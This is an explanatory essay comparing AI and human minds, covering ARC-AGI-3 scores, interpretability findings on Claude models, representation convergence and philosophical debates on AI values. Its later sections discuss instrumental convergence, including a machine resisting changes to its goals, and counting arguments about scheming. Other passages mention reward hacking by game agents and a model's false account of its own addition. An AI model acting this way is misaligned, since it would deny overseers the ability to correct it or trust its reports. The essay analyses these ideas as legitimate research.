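The AI researcher François Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games, each a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players can press a few keys or click on a cell, without being told what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that seem to pursue goals.

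The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, but a game qualified if as few as two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed all its levels at the first attempt.

A machine's score depends on how many actions it takes. If h is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and a is the number the machine takes, its score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a cap just above the human level. A machine that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a machine that completed only the first, as efficiently as people do, would score 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent. The best system in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent over the whole test, so it had hardly got started.

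The foundation suggested that this was because models could reason well only in subjects their training had covered, while human reasoning has no such limit. If so, people had an ability that machines lacked, which would have been a difference in kind, though perhaps a superficial one. At first the scores fitted this view. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18 per cent. But Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

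Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. The lower score is the right one to compare with the 0.50 per cent of March, but the higher one may be fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

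The set-up had already caused an argument. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning. Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings available to every user are fair but harnesses made for the benchmark are not. The foundation had seen one such harness raise Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and leave it at zero on another. Most of the intelligence in the successful run had come from the people who designed the harness.

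By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These are probably Provider Adapter scores, because the original GPT-6 is at 99.95 per cent on the same list. Other recent models are far more uneven. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which people infer a rule from a few coloured grids in about 30 seconds, but only 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

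Astra finished the games, and in a Provider Adapter run at its maximum reasoning effort it took fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even once they could solve the games, but acknowledged that this was wrong for the best models.

But the score counts only actions that change the game, so a player loses no points for considering thousands of possibilities between moves. Astra's high-effort run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Price is a crude measure of thinking, but the gap suggests that the model computed a great deal for each move.

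Astra's method is clearer from its notes, where it invented a compact notation for each game. An entry such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded a player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. A person playing the same game would more likely see a figure beside a wall. But Astra received each frame as text, so its notation may reflect the form of its input more than a strange way of thinking. Notation can also differ from the thinking behind it, as with chess players, who write coordinates though few would say they think in them.

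Equal scores don't show whether people and models use the same method, much as the child and the librarian could both give the right sum. If people and models got stuck on the same levels and made the same wrong guesses about the rules, that would be some evidence that they use similar methods. Researchers can also record every internal state of a language model while it works, which they can't do with a person.

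### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, arrives at its answers. They built a replacement network that approximately reproduces the model's activity using 30 million features, many of which people can name. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed or strengthened features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the trace predicted.

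Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths through its network, rather than working from right to left and carrying a 1. One path estimated the size of the sum from the approximate sizes of the two numbers, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. The model then combined the two results to get 95.

This method needs only a rough estimate of the sum. Suppose the first path places the sum between 88 and 97, and the other path gives a last digit of 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. The answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The same works for any ten consecutive whole numbers, since each last digit occurs among them exactly once. The model never needs to carry a digit, because the estimate already takes both whole numbers into account.

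This differs from the schoolbook method, but its parts are familiar. A shopper adding £36 and £59 may think "a bit under a hundred", and someone who knows that 6 + 9 ends in 5 may use this to check a bill. Even a child using the schoolbook method has memorised the sums of single digits. The model is unusual because it estimates the total and works out the last digit at the same time, then combines the two to get the exact answer. Its algorithm differs from most people's, but hardly in a way that anyone would call alien. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model used the same circuitry in text that did not look like arithmetic, so it had not just memorised this sum.

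The two methods should also produce different errors. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. The model would also get 85 if its estimate were too low, but it would get 105 if the estimate were too high, and forgetting to carry cannot produce that error.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku said that it had used the method taught in school, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own internal method for doing them. If so, the false explanation is not a lie, because the model produces the kind of account people give, and nothing in its training required that account to match what it had done.

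People also misreport their own thinking. "Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they gave an explanation that, like Haiku's, sounded reasonable but was wrong. They talked about quality, and when asked whether the position had influenced them, nearly all said no.

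The similarity has a limit. A child who has just added in columns can report the steps correctly because she took them deliberately, one after another, but she cannot say how she remembered that six and nine make fifteen. Haiku's sum was more like remembering, since the model produced the answer without writing down any working. A model that writes out its steps and uses them to reach the answer may follow the schoolbook method, however it computes each line internally. The addition study is therefore good evidence that a model's explanation of its unwritten processing can be false, but it does not show that written reasoning always misrepresents how a model reached its answer.

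Haiku's procedures resembled human ones more closely in other cases. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found features for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Here too the model used more than one route, because a shortcut from the question to the answer ran alongside this chain of reasoning. In another test it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. Although the model produces one word at a time, it had in effect chosen the rhyme first, as a human poet might.

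Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those successes. In the poems, they found features for planned words about half the time. They also had to label the features themselves, which made them more likely to find procedures that people can recognise. Haiku's other procedures may therefore be stranger.

### Which objects belong together

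The Texas features suggest that a model can represent states and their capitals much as people do. Psychologists often compare a wider range of concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. A person who sees a knife, a spanner and a plate might exclude the plate, because the other two are tools, or the spanner, because the other two belong in a kitchen. Thousands of such choices show which similarities matter most to the person.

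In "Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models" (2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to language models, including some that can also process images. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, covering less than half a per cent of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

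The researchers then worked backwards from the choices to a list of numbers for each object. Suppose there are only two numbers, for how much an object is a tool and how much it belongs in a kitchen, and that the knife has (2, 1), the spanner (2, 0) and the plate (0, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the similarity of each pair:

knife and spanner: 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4
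knife and plate: 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2
spanner and plate: 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0.

The knife and the spanner are the most similar, so the plate is the odd one out. If a thinker gave the knife (1, 2) instead, it would be closer to the plate, and the spanner would be the odd one out. Two thinkers can use the same dimensions and still group things differently because they weight those dimensions differently.

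Du and colleagues needed 66 dimensions to capture the models' choices. People could interpret most of these dimensions, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human data. The objects' values on the dimensions also matched patterns of activity in human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' object concepts share fundamental features with human ones but are not identical to them.

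However, the 66 dimensions summarise the models' answers and were not found inside the models. A language model has read many sentences in which people group knives with spanners or with plates, and it could reproduce these groupings through a process quite different from the one people use. The match with brain activity has the same weakness, because any system that grouped objects as people do would show some match with the brains that produce those groupings. The study is strong evidence that people and models sort everyday objects similarly, but weaker evidence that they use similar processes to do so.

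*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) suggests that the resemblance is likely to fail for concepts that depend on the senses and bodily movement. It compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, represented 4,442 words on dimensions such as emotion, mental imagery, the senses and movement. The models agreed strongly with people on dimensions that had little to do with the body, but less well on the senses and movement. GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and its gains were associated with its visual training and extended to related dimensions such as touch.

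These models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones. The pattern makes sense, though, because a system that has only read about lemons can learn that they are sour and yellow, and even that people wince when they bite into one, but only from descriptions. More kinds of input brought GPT-4 closer to people, which suggests that some of the difference was a matter of degree and came from the models' training data. It is less clear whether training data could remove all of the difference, since a model would still have no mouth to taste with.

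### Whether networks converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained only on pictures and networks trained only on text are developing similar internal states, a similarity that could not come from copying the same sentences. They called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of real things. A photograph of a cat and the sentence "a cat sat on the wall" are both, in this sense, shadows of the same event. Under the hypothesis, networks converge on a single statistical model of the reality behind their data as they become larger and more capable.

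To test whether two networks represent things similarly, researchers give one network a set of pictures and the other the captions of those pictures. They compare relations between items rather than the activations themselves, because the thousandth number in one network has no particular relation to the thousandth in the other. For each picture, they list the k other pictures that the first network represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption in the second network. If k is 10 and three of the listed pictures have their captions on the second list, the score for that item is 0.3. The average score over all items measures how similar the two networks' lists are.

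Huh and colleagues reported that better language models agreed more closely with vision models. The agreement was modest, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be perfect, and they left open whether the likeness was weak or was strong but obscured by noise. Other measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items, including those far apart, had also seemed to show convergence.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence came from the measures themselves. Some scores rise when networks simply have more numbers for each item. If d is the number of activations and n the number of items, the similarity that global measures report between two unrelated networks grows roughly with

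d / n.

With the same thousand pictures, a network twice as wide will therefore tend to look more similar to anything. Scores for shared neighbours suffer much less. For two unrelated networks, the expected score is

k / (n − 1),

which is 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,001 items, however wide the networks are.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The best of 2,304 comparisons will usually score higher than the best of 144, even if all of them are noise. Larger networks are generally both wider and deeper, so both effects make them appear to converge.

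Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that a picture of a cat might go with a sentence about a bridge. Any similarity that remained was an accident of the method. They repeated the shuffling many times and set a threshold that few of the shuffled scores exceeded. They counted real scores below the threshold as zero and rescaled higher scores so that a perfect match still counted as one. When the original study reported the best match among many layers, they also took the best match from each shuffled comparison.

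After this correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. Each item's neighbours still overlapped to a significant extent between networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text, but the distances between neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on local relations and not on one overall structure. Similarly, two people who draw a map of their town from memory might agree on which shops stand next to each other but differ on the distances and on where the river runs.

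*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found that the results depend heavily on how strict the comparison is. It compared how 204 pairs of models represent the similarity between items, using increasingly strict standards for a match. Under loose standards, larger vision models matched language models better. As the standards tightened, both the match and the larger models' advantage weakened substantially.

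None of these comparisons includes people, and convergence between networks would bear on human thought only if people converged on the same features. Some researchers expect that they do. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are more likely to match human brain responses than features peculiar to one network. The hypothesis seems plausible, because features that many different learners find useful are more likely to reflect the world than an accident of design.

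But whatever agreement exists may instead come from the people who took the photographs, chose their subjects and wrote the captions. A vision model and a language model may both represent cats as close to dogs because both learned from material that people had selected, and people care more about whether an animal makes a good pet than about its liver chemistry. Networks trained on such data could converge on a human view of the world without showing that other minds would reach it too. A better test would use networks trained on data that nobody had selected for human interest, such as continuous recordings from the sea floor. AlphaZero gives some support to the view that the task matters as well, although people invented the rules of chess.

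### A workspace in the middle layers

Two minds could have similar concepts and still use them differently. People cannot access most of the processing in their brains. They recognise a face without knowing how, and keep their balance without thinking about it. When they are aware of something, such as a plan for dinner, they can describe it, hold it in mind, and use it for almost any purpose.

Global workspace theory explains this difference by how the brain is organised. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, each largely cut off from the others. One process analyses sounds, for example, while another controls the hands. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read from. If a cook smells burning, the information can reach the processes that turn the head, recall what is in the oven,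 and produce the words "the rice!" The workspace holds very little at a time, so pieces of information compete for entry. In the version that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, entry involves a sudden burst of activity called ignition. Many researchers accept the theory, but it has rivals.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in their Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for internal states that the model was in a position to put into words. They measured how a small change to the activations h at a given layer and position would affect the activations in the final layer, from which the model's words come. They averaged this over later positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

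J = average of (change in h at the final layer) / (change in h at the given layer).

The averaging matters because an internal state might lead to the word "Paris" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. A state that makes "Paris" more likely across many contexts is better evidence that the model has the concept ready for use. The researchers called this technique the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such rates of change. It gives a direction in the activations for every token in the model's vocabulary. They called the states formed by adding together a few of these directions J-space.

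In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its answer only counted to five, but in the middle layers the lens picked out the words "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. It also picked out "thoughts" and "consciousness", which is not evidence that the model was conscious, since the prompt had mentioned introspection.

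Gurnee and colleagues selected these states only because the model could report them, but found that they also had other properties that the theory attributes to the workspace. The model could bring a concept into the J-space on instruction, use it in silent reasoning, and apply it to different tasks. The J-space also contained only a small part of what the model represented. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

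Suppressing the J-space left the model's fluency intact. This is evidence against the objection that the J-space's role is less surprising in a language model than in a brain because a language model produces only words, so states that influence words are bound to matter to whatever it does. If that were the explanation, fluency should have suffered most. A training experiment is even harder to explain this way. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement vanished when they removed the new concepts from the J-space, so concepts the model was ready to state had influenced its behaviour even when it didn't state them.

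The J-space may also help explain the false report about how 36 and 59 were added. If a model can report only a small part of its processing, the two paths of the addition may lie outside that part, as memory processes do in people. The model would then have to reconstruct its method from general knowledge about sums. This is a conjecture, because the addition study examined a different model and did not use the lens.

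The organisation of a language model still differs from the brain's in important ways. The brain's workspace depends on loops, in which activity passes back and forth between regions and sustains itself. When a language model computes a single token, information passes only from the first layer to the last. The model also has no obviously separate processors for sight or hearing. Gurnee and colleagues saw some competition for entry to the J-space, but could not tell whether this competition resembles ignition. They claim that the model shares many of the workspace's functions but only some of its structure, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

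Anthropic was studying its own models, but it also sought outside criticism. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the company revised its report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an openly available model and concludes that the finding does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

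The lens finds concepts by their connection to single tokens, most of which are words or pieces of words, though Gurnee and colleagues have extended it to some longer phrases. It therefore shares the bias toward human concepts that Pierucci and colleagues found in other methods.

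## Whether a different mind must have different values

The odd way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is no evidence of what the model would do with the answer. Philosophers have proposed several premises that would connect strange thinking to strange values. The most plausible is that a mind can value only what it has concepts for.

### The vet and the tomcat

Two minds can want opposite things even if they think alike, and the same thing even if they think very differently. A litter of newborn kittens provides examples of both.

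| | Same aim | Opposite aims |
|---|---|---|
| Similar thinking | Two vets try to save the kittens | The mother cat guards the kittens from a tomcat that tries to kill them |
| Different thinking | A vet and the mother cat both try to keep the kittens alive | A vet guards the kittens from the tomcat |

Whether two minds think alike does not determine whether they want the same things. A vet treating a litter of kittens relies on anatomy and pharmacology, of which the mother cat knows nothing, yet both want the kittens to survive. A tomcat has much the same senses and cunning as the mother, but he may kill her kittens. People who think alike can also conflict, as when two brothers with the same upbringing each want the whole of their parents' house.

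The table does not show that thinking and values are unrelated. Two vets probably agree on more than a vet and a cat do. But evolution and upbringing shape both how animals think and what they value, so the two tend to vary together. A machine's makers might shape them separately.

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, keeps them separate by definition. An agent's beliefs are probabilities, and its values are utilities, numbers that measure how much it wants each outcome. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

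expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome).

Suppose two agents can each control the gates of a dam before a storm. Both believe that opening the gates will leave enough water to generate 40 units of electricity and will certainly prevent a flood. Both also believe that keeping them shut gives a 90 per cent chance of 100 units and a 10 per cent chance of a flood that destroys 500 homes and stops the turbines. The first agent cares only about electricity:

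open: 40
shut: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

The second cares only about homes:

open: 0
shut: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−500) = −50.

The first agent keeps the gates shut and the second opens them. Neither has made a mistake, and learning more about the dam would not make them agree. If the chance of a flood rose to 70 per cent, the first agent would expect only 30 units from keeping the gates shut, so it would open them too. An observer who saw only that storm might conclude that both agents cared about the homes.

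### Orthogonality and convergence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His main argument is that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. For example, a chess program that searches for winning moves could instead search for moves that force its own defeat. It would need to relearn which positions are promising, but it could search in the same way.

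Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He did not count irrational goals as exceptions. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom replied that such a man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do.

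Bostrom's thesis fits the Scottish philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom did not rely on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

Bostrom also argued for instrumental convergence, which Heylighen rejects. Bostrom discussed five goals that agents with very different final goals would often pursue as means: survival, keeping their present final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. For example, a machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi can expect to calculate fewer of them if someone makes it want to write poetry instead. It therefore has a reason to resist that change to its goals, even though it would be content with poetry afterwards.

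A modest goal does not always lead to modest behaviour. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still reduce the small chance that it has miscounted. Suppose this chance is 1 per cent and each recount removes nine tenths of it. The chance falls to 0.1 per cent, then 0.01, but never reaches zero, so a machine with no other goal would keep counting and would use any spare resources to check its work. A small penalty for each recount would be enough to stop it. If the penalty were as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the machine would stop after four recounts.

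The other instrumental goals have limits too. Bostrom noted that an agent with poor technology or equally powerful rivals may not find expansion worthwhile. Better reasoning isn't always useful either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

Where convergence holds, different minds will behave alike in some ways, but that doesn't necessarily make them easier to live with. Immanuel Kant told of King Francis I of France, who claimed to be in perfect harmony with the Emperor Charles V because both wanted Milan. A machine that wanted electricity to calculate pi and a town that wanted it for heating would likewise be competing for the same thing. Wiener had warned that a machine will pursue a purpose as people described it, even if they described it badly. Bostrom argued that even a harmless purpose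 can give a machine reasons to compete with people.

### From possible minds to probable ones

Three claims about intelligent machines with alien values are easy to run together:

- Such machines are possible.
- Such machines are likely, unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent them.
- Such machines are what developers will in fact build, given their methods and their reasons for building them.

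The orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that a different mind could have different values. Bostrom said in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a machine a chosen goal might be hard in practice. But he also thought it would be easier to build a machine that wanted only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human-like values. This was reasonable in 2012, because people imagined programmers writing the goal in by hand. It is less obvious for systems that start by learning to predict human writing, since people rarely write about having such a goal.

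The usual argument for the second claim starts from the space of possible minds that Sloman had described. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argued that all human minds occupy a tiny region of this space. Almost any change to a gene that many other genes depend on does damage, so evolution has kept the basic design of the brain the same in everyone. Engineers don't have this constraint, so two AI systems might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Bostrom illustrated how similar human minds are by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but someone who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose.

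Yudkowsky used the argument mainly as a warning against generalising. Artists for old science-fiction magazines drew insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find the same things attractive as the artist did. If every mind that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer is possible, a claim about all of them has about 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false. This counts equally against the claims that all intelligent machines will be kind and that all of them will be hostile.

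The second claim follows only if building a machine is something like drawing a mind from this space. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) sets out the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, anyone drawing from it should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The argument is that few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a machine will probably have a goal that is not.

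Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that reasoning of this form would also prove that neural networks cannot learn to add. Their immediate target was an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. They took an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, which gives

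19,999^100,000,000

ways of assigning answers, a number with about 430 million digits. Even among the assignments that get all 992 training sums right, almost every one gets most of the other sums wrong. A counting argument therefore predicts that the network will fail on new sums, but in fact it learns to add.

Networks that fail in this way exist. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but ended at one that was right 98.5 per cent of the time. So the number of possible networks that fail is a poor guide to how often training produces one.

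A small calculation shows how much depends on the odds. Suppose a machine could end up with any of 1,000 goals and its makers want just one of them. If all are equally likely, the chance of getting the right one is 0.1 per cent. If training makes that goal 10,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is

10,000 / (10,000 + 999) ≈ 91 per cent.

The number of goals is the same in both cases.

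Critics of the essay replied that the argument should count the settings of a network's weights that produce each assignment of answers, rather than the assignments themselves. Simple patterns such as addition correspond to far more settings than irregular ones, so the argument then predicts that networks will learn to add, and the parody no longer applies. This is a good defence of counting, but the defender now has to show that training favours alien goals over the intended ones, and the size of the space doesn't help her do that.

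Another reply is that goals differ from sums. A network with the wrong method of addition will get some training sums wrong, and training will correct it, but a system capable of scheming can give every answer its trainers want whatever its goal, so training has nothing to correct. This helps the counting argument only if the system has already become a capable schemer with a goal of its own, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish. Others pointed out that engineers worked for years to make networks succeed on new examples, so the networks' success does not show that good values would come without similar work.

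One experiment, which a participant in the discussion cited against simple counting, gives some support to both sides. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. It acquired this unintended goal because running right had always led to the coin in training. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the program learned to go for the coin. A few varied examples were enough to fix the problem, but the researchers had to know what to vary.

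Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network's goals are separate from its abilities. A system whose goal could be replaced with any other would need knowledge useful for every possible goal, but training usually favours networks that specialise. They regard goals as only patterns in behaviour. If this is right, changing a network's goals may also change its abilities. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, since some other machine could combine the new goal with the old abilities, but it would be less useful for predicting what will happen to the networks people train.

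Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since defended the third claim directly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, summarises them as arguing that continued use of present training methods will produce alien minds with preferences very different from ours. The essay objects that they support this with an analogy to evolution rather than testable evidence. This is the right kind of objection, because what developers will build depends on how training works.

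### Whether reason leads to morality

Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent machine would not have alien values, because it would work out what is right, as it would work out everything else, and then act on it.

The everyday form of the argument is that clever people reason better about everything, including morals. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were early admirers of Hitler, and many of the other great scientists of the time were Jewish and had reasons to oppose him unrelated to their intelligence. In a more careful version of the argument, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what is morally relevant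 and learning to notice what is relevant to the truth depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, engineers could hardly remove the first ability without damaging the second.

Dung replies that this argument does not address the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals but not from skill at moral reasoning. A machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It would have no reason to change that goal in response to its papers, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

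But people sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, so Dung has to explain why a machine would not. He first suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody gives up. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause they came to believe in. He suggests more convincingly that engineers using reinforcement learning can reward almost anything, and the system will become good at obtaining it. For example, some game-playing systems learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use any reward they chose to train a machine to solve a wide range of real problems.

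Kant would have rejected the separation between moral reasoning and motive. He held that morality binds every rational being, human or not, because it follows from reason itself. His best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man cannot consistently will that everyone act as he does. A machine could follow this reasoning as well as Kant and still reply that it only wants to make a false promise itself, and has no wish for everyone to do so. A Kantian would answer that anyone who thinks she has a reason to do something must accept that others in her position have the same reason. That seems right, but it isn't enough, because a poker player can accept that her opponent has as much reason to win as she does without having any reason to help him.

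The moral-realist version has more steps. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If both are true, and people or machines can discover the moral truths, then a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, would presumably discover them and be motivated to act on them. Dung takes this argument from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström and notes that its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about

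0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 27 per cent

would hold both, although Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism.

He thinks the argument misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An amoralist can tell you accurately what is right and wrong but is completely unmoved by it. An internalist can accept that such people exist, but holds that they aren't making sincere moral judgements when they say that killing is wrong. A machine could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist would conclude that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

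This reply works if the amoralist and the saint can be equally intelligent. Someone will deny this if they think a person can't fully understand why suffering is bad without being moved by it. But they would still have to show that this deeper understanding makes a machine better at planning or science. If it doesn't, a machine could lack it and be just as dangerous.

The American philosopher Steve Petersen made a different argument in his 2017 essay "Superintelligence as Superethical". He argued that a goal as complicated as human welfare is too hard to write down in advance, so a machine would have to learn it, which would require reasoning about its own goals. He suggested that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of other agents, so this reasoning might turn out to be ethical. His claim that the machine must learn its goal answers part of Dung's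 argument, because a machine unsure of its goal has a reason to think about it. But where its reasoning leads will depend on what it treats as evidence about the goal, and if it treats its owner's wishes as the evidence, it may serve a bad owner very well.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses without noticing. In the paper's reconstruction, the standard argument for this fear has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The first premise concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. If the word changes meaning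 between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program with purely instrumental intelligence is no danger because it never considers anything except the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think like the general, and they argue that it could then also ask whether winning at chess is worth so much.

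Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think, "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning," but not that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing its opponent would hurt. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a machine capable of the first thought should be incapable of the others.

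They are right about that, but the argument they criticise is compatible with the machine having all of these thoughts. A burglar can know that the owner will be upset and still take the jewels. Similarly, a machine could know that stabbing hurts, and even use this knowledge to plan, without counting the pain against the plan. The first premise then requires a machine that can think about anything relevant to its goals, and the second requires that this thinking doesn't correct its goals. Both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense, broad skill at finding means.

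Müller and Cannon foresaw the reply that a machine may have moral insight without moral motivation. They call this an additional assumption that its defenders must argue for. It is hardly additional, since the orthogonality thesis was about final goals from the start, but they are right that it needs an argument. That argument is most convincing for a machine with one clear, fixed goal. People have many vague, conflicting goals, and when they reflect they use some to criticise others. A machine with a similar mixture might change its mind in the same way.

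Moral reflection by a machine could end badly for people. Müller and Cannon remark that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not defend this view. A machine that reached this conclusion by careful moral reasoning would not have alien values in the usual sense, but it would still be unsafe.

### Valuing what one can conceive

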